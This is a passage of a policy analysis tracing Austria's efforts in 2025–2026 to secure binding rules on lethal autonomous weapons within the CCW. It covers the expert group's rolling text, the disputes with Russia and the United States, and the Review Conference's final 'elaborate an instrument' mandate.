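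Austria also had some success on smaller points. The text keeps the word "lethal" but covers systems that only injure people or damage objects. It describes the weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of parts. Article 36 had warned that an earlier phrase, "integrated combination", might exclude weapons whose components are in different places, and Austria favoured a broad reading too. Despite Russia's reservations in 2021, the text includes a general statement of the Martens clause, which Austria had cited in 2019.

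The text's central standard is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It is weaker than Austria's meaningful human control, mainly because of the verbs used with it. Such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with the law, and states "should" ensure it through the listed measures. In Austria's 2023 paper, those who authorise an attack "must" meet the conditions, and a system that makes this impossible is unlawful. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 version that still prohibited weapons operating without context-appropriate control and judgement, but that prohibition had been removed by December 2025. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit prohibition and for the return of a deleted passage requiring a weapon's effects to be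 "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to its users. The text therefore has no direct counterpart to Austria's test of whether people can explain the effects.

The text also lacks Austria's dignity ban. The closest provision is a recommendation to restrict the weapons' targets to "military objects". Read literally, this would rule out targeting soldiers, but its stated purpose is to reduce harm to civilians. States that want to use the weapons against fighters would be very unlikely to accept the literal reading. The only reference to ethics is a duty to have "due regard for ethical considerations". The text does not mention human rights law by name or provide for the regular international review of implementation that Austria wanted.

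### Who objected to Austria's rules

The main objection came from states that wanted the group to restate existing law. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a rival paper in March 2023 (Moyes and Sohrabi, *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere*, 2023). Its draft articles, *CCW/GGE.1/2023/WP.4/Rev.1* (2023), were meant to clarify how the cardinal principles of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons. By 2025 Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had joined the sponsors (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*).

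The title of the rival articles also includes "prohibitions and other regulatory measures", so the two camps agreed on more than their dispute over a treaty suggests. They differed over whether the prohibitions should go beyond humanitarian law. The rolling text largely stays within that law, since its first prohibition covers weapons that are already unlawful to use.

Austria saw a use even for rules that apply existing law to a particular weapon. In remarks at the UN in New York, Austria (2025) pointed out that many disarmament treaties apply general humanitarian law in this way. A legal review can only test a weapon against existing rules, so more specific rules make the review more effective. In the expert group, Austria had also noticed that states understood "control" and "predictability" quite differently, although both ideas derive from existing law. If each government applies its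 own understanding, the same weapon could be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

The wording on control was a compromise. In one debate, according to a United Nations transcript, a delegation said it would have preferred "human involvement", as the United Kingdom had suggested the day before, but could accept "control and judgment". Later drafts put "judgement", the word the United States had favoured in 2018, ahead of "control". In den Bosch reported in the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that delegations also disagreed about how to characterise the weapon, including whether to cover existing defensive systems and what role the operator must have. The December text leaves open the possibility of excluding certain types of systems, which might remove the ship's missile defence from the rules altogether.

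The supporters of the dignity rule had not made their case fully either. In a study by SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, experts worked through scenarios under a two-tier approach and differed on the types of targets to allow, among other things. They often drew lines on ethical grounds but rarely explained them in depth. The same criticism applies to Austria's 2023 paper, which states the dignity ban in one sentence and gives no reasons. Austria made a clearer argument in New York in 2025. It said that sensors and algorithms reduce the target to data points and so treat a person as an object, and that the machine that kills has neither judgement nor empathy. This still does not settle which attacks on people would be permissible.

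### The statement of 42 states and the General Assembly

On 5 September 2025 Brazil told the expert group that the rolling text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations". Thirty-nine parties, including Austria, and three observer states, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand, supported Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). The parties were ready to negotiate and settle the remaining differences within the CCW. By late November the statement had the support of 42 parties, not counting observers, according to Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025).

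Belgium, France, Germany, Spain and Sweden, which had opposed new international law in April 2018, all supported the statement. None of the eleven sponsors of the rival draft articles did, and neither did China, India, Israel or Russia. The statement refers to "an instrument" without calling it legally binding, which may have helped some governments to join. To form this broader coalition, Austria had to endorse as a starting point a text that did not include its dignity ban.

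Austria had meanwhile taken the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a few states cannot block a resolution that most members support. In October 2022 it coordinated a joint statement there, supported by 70 states, and then introduced the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons with states from several regions. The Assembly adopted it on 22 December 2023 with 152 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, 2024) and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In April 2024 more than 1,000 people, including delegates from 144 states, attended a conference Austria held in Vienna, and 40 states later associated themselves with its summary. A second resolution that year led to the consultations in New York in May 2025, and a third, in 2025, called on the expert group to complete its elements under its current mandate. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, Kmentt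 (2026), Austria's ambassador in Geneva, explains that the Assembly includes states outside the CCW, can discuss human rights, proliferation and security, and can press the expert group to produce results. He added that the consultations had also given the group's chair a wider range of views to draw on. Austria called the New York talks a "bridge" to Geneva, and in April 2026 Kmentt still hoped that the rolling text would become the basis for negotiations in the CCW.

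## The second attempt at a negotiating mandate in 2026

The expert group's last session under its mandate opened on 31 August 2026. Austria hoped to turn the rolling text into a basis for negotiations. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegations that they had the room for only thirty more hours, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the meeting. In March, Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree", in which states reach agreement by deleting paragraphs, as WILPF, the women's peace organisation behind Reaching Critical Will, reported. States reached agreement at the session in roughly this way.

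On Friday 4 September the chair suspended the meeting with work still to do and stopped the clock, a device that lets a conference run past its deadline. The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September.

### The agreed elements

The report contains a "set of elements" of a possible instrument. In den Bosch summarised them a week later at the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, according to another machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements characterise the weapon, affirm that humanitarian law applies to it, and require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with that law. They also include measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

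The characterisation was the hardest part to agree on, and the final version was fairly broad. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding of it before the adoption. Whether a system meets the characterisation depends on what it can do, regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function. A missile defence system with an automatic mode would therefore seem to qualify even if its crew seldom uses that mode.

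He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", which covers targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. The exception does not apply if they give the weapon only a category and it selects the objects within it. On this reading, a munition sent against one identified column of tanks may fall outside the characterisation, while one sent to search for tanks falls inside it.

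Turkey joined the consensus with a long list of reservations. It put on record that the several paragraphs containing the word "must" only reflect obligations a state already has. It did not accept control and human judgement as a new legal standard, and it opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument. Other governments may well read the text the same way, so states still disagree to some extent about the effect of the wording they agreed on.

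### What the text lost

Human Rights Watch lists the main changes. The final version covers only humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered international law as a whole. It no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to "certain states, including Russia and the United States".

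Most of these losses affected positions that Austria had defended for years. It had wanted human rights law and criminal law to apply alongside humanitarian law, and its 2023 paper proposed banning weapons whose effects people cannot explain or predict. One idea from that paper may survive. In den Bosch said the measures on risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which resembles Austria's "adequate functional understanding".

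France named further gaps at the preparatory meeting, including the review of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. These limits go back to the commentary that Austria and eight other states submitted in 2020. Turkey still had a reservation about mission parameters shortly before the final round of talks, so the limits may have been dropped in the last hours.

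Austria told the same meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations". It complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. It nevertheless called the common understanding "no minor feat" and wanted the Review Conference to adopt a mandate to negotiate a protocol based on the agreed elements. It argued that another discussion mandate would not resolve the issues left open in the final week.

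### More time or more will

The United States disagreed about the cause of the gaps. It said the group had needed more time on some issues, such as how existing humanitarian law applies to the weapons and when states should review a modified system. It asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges on national practice. It did not reject negotiations outright in this statement, and it spoke of developing "an instrument", but the work it described was to clarify existing law.

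Russia saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions or prohibitions on lethal autonomous weapons, which it thought could reduce harm in war. It accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law but, as in 2018, wanted states to choose the forms and methods of that control themselves. It thought the expert group should remain a forum for discussions.

The American argument is somewhat persuasive on technical questions. It is difficult to decide when a software update makes a weapon new enough to need another legal review, and thirty days of formal meetings over three years is not much. But lack of time does not explain why a reference to ethics already in the draft had to be removed. Austria's explanation is better on that point: some states did not want the provision, and further discussion alone was unlikely to change that.

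The expert group recommended that the parties use the Review Conference to endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and to decide by consensus how the work should continue.

### The seven-state proposal

In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a joint proposal for a negotiating mandate. According to Løvold, it would have set up an open-ended expert group to negotiate a protocol in Geneva in 2027, in three sessions totalling twenty-five days. The existing group had ten days in 2026. The new group would have had to deliver a draft protocol to the parties' annual meeting later that year.

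The proposal did not specify any prohibitions or restrictions. Negotiations were to build on the expert group's conclusions and recommendations, in particular the September elements. The 2018 proposal, by contrast, had required meaningful human control but named neither a deadline nor a protocol. By 2026 the sponsors had an agreed text to start from. Leaving the content open avoided an early dispute, but it meant starting from a text they considered too weak.

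Brazil had co-sponsored both proposals, while Chile was not among the seven. Belgium's sponsorship was the more striking change, since the country had opposed new international law in April 2018. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose president had joined the UN Secretary-General in calling for a treaty, welcomed the initiative.

### The Peruvian draft

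On 23 October Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru released his own draft. He was due to chair Main Committee II, the conference committee responsible for new protocols and autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) compares the two timetables in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

| | Seven-state proposal | Schialer's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating days | 25 in 2027 | 15 in 2027 and 15 in 2028 |
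| Intended result | Draft protocol | Draft protocol |
| Completion | 2027 | 2028 |

Schialer's draft offered five more days in total but a year's delay. The slower pace allowed governments to consult their militaries and lawyers between rounds, but it also gave the objecting states an extra year to hold up the work. Stop Killer Robots wanted a strict one-year deadline and said states should reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol. Egypt also asked for a fixed timeframe. Schialer's draft still kept the two things that mattered most to the seven, a negotiation and a protocol, and it became the main text at the conference.

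### The vote of 29 October

Supporters of negotiations could show how many states agreed with them in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and decides by vote. On 29 October, Løvold reported, the committee adopted a resolution urging the CCW parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

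This request was stronger than the previous year's, when the UN General Assembly had mentioned only "future negotiations". But the new resolution did not require the instrument to be a protocol or legally binding, so a government could vote for it without wanting a treaty. At least 35 of the 163 governments that voted for it were not parties to the CCW.

The September count by Human Rights Watch is a better measure of support within the Convention. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties. The 70 parties are a majority, five more than a request for a conference under Article 8 would need. Panama had raised the Article 8 route at the preparatory meeting. It had also suggested limiting the expert group to five days a year if the parties merely renewed the old mandate, because it doubted that another round of the same discussions was worth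 the cost.

### The European Union's right to speak

The Review Conference had to adopt an agenda before it could discuss either draft. Russia objected to observer organisations speaking during debates. The objection was aimed mainly at the European Union, which had attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine.

Russia had already set a similar condition at the expert group's session in August, where it agreed to the rules of procedure only on the understanding that observers would not accuse states. The chair took note and the session went ahead. On 12 and 13 November, however, two annual meetings on existing CCW protocols ended without adopting their agendas, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*.

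Russia wanted observers to speak only in a single slot at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". Under its proposal, the whole slot would end if any party complained of a breach. Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU Council, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany argued that the proposal would take powers away from the conference president. The United States also objected, siding with the Europeans on this point.

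The dispute stalled the five-day conference when it opened on Monday 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By Tuesday delegations were discussing the mandate, and Pakistan told them that this one decision would make or break the Convention's credibility.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The parties bargained over the mandate behind closed doors. The fullest account is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which favours a treaty. By this account, early in the week a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The text then changed repeatedly.

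| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night, first change | A "protocol" |
| Friday night, second change | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" |
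| Friday night, third change | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The instrument's purpose had also narrowed. Under Thursday evening's draft, it would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Friday afternoon's "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework for protocols.

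The mixed instrument of Friday night was less of a surprise. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, had said in September that it wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining legal and political commitments. The majority gave up certainty about the legal form to keep negotiations alive. By two in the morning they had also given up the word "protocol", but Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates in the corridors said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow that would allow negotiations of any kind, in which case no mandate to negotiate could have won Russia's agreement, however it described the instrument.

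Løvold blames both the United States and Russia, but attributes the objections in the final hours to Russia alone. The American role is clearer at the earlier stages. The Swissinfo report that Ziegler reposted also names the United States among the opponents of a specific negotiating mandate, and says nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of one. Shortly before the conference, the Austrian newspaper Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026) had listed India, Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents of binding rules. In its own, milder statement in September, India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology.

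### What the new mandate changed

The new mandate requires the group to elaborate an instrument, rather than only elements of one as in the 2023 mandate, and the talks run to 2028. This is a real step because the group will find it harder to stop at a list of points.

The choice of verb matters less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. That mandate named a convention, whereas the CCW mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding and whether it will prohibit anything, so voluntary guidelines could satisfy it. An objecting state can also still block a treaty, either in the expert group or when the parties consider the group's result.

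The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" and described it as a mandate to begin drafting. Switzerland had presided over the conference and had reason to present it as a success, but it had also wanted a binding instrument, so it did not approve simply because it was content with delay. The German newspaper taz's *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026) was less positive, reporting a minimal consensus that left unclear when any limits would come and what form they would take.

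Campaigners saw almost no value in the agreement. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on AI, called it "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said delay put civilians at risk because armed forces were already using the technology. The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubted that the existing negotiating framework was still viable.

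The task has moved from elements to an instrument, so critics who call the new mandate "empty" go too far. But they are right that the parties made no commitment to a treaty, which was central to Austria's proposal. Russia and the United States can accept the mandate without changing the positions they held in September.

### Austria after the conference

Heute's *Meinl-Reisinger warnt bei UN vor "Terminator"-Szenario* (2026) reported that Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, had called for clear international rules on autonomous weapons in her September speech to the UN. After the conference, she called the result disappointing and said it did not reflect the urgency of the issue. According to Al Bayan's *النمسا تطالب بقواعد واضحة لأسلحة الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات القاتلة* (2026), an agency report of 22 November, she added that Austria had fought for a stronger basis for negotiations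 and would continue its efforts.

On 30 November the foreign affairs committee of the Austrian parliament's lower house voted unanimously for a motion by the three governing parties. The motion calls on the minister to keep working for a binding ban on autonomous weapons without human control over critical functions, especially target selection and the use of force. It also calls for a common EU position and a legal framework for all other autonomous weapons. Austria thus kept to the two-tier approach after the conference dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate.

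According to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026), the Greens also wanted a national law against fully autonomous weapons that operate unpredictably and select human targets. Gudrun Kugler of the governing People's Party said there were concerns about Austria acting alone. David Stögmüller of the Greens countered that Austria could not credibly demand a ban abroad without adopting one itself. Stögmüller has a point, though a national ban would put little pressure on Russia or the United States.

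The motion directs Austria's efforts to the UN in particular and does not propose a separate treaty process, although others had already called for one. Two days before the conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process outside the CCW, modelled on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. After the conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them elsewhere.

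Moving the issue outside the Convention would divide the supporters of a treaty as well as separate them from its opponents. South Africa had asked for a clear negotiating mandate in September, but warned in the same statement against such a move because separate forums could deepen the divisions. South Korea and India gave similar warnings. Austria would have to persuade at least some of these governments before a process elsewhere could have as much support as Austria had found in Geneva.
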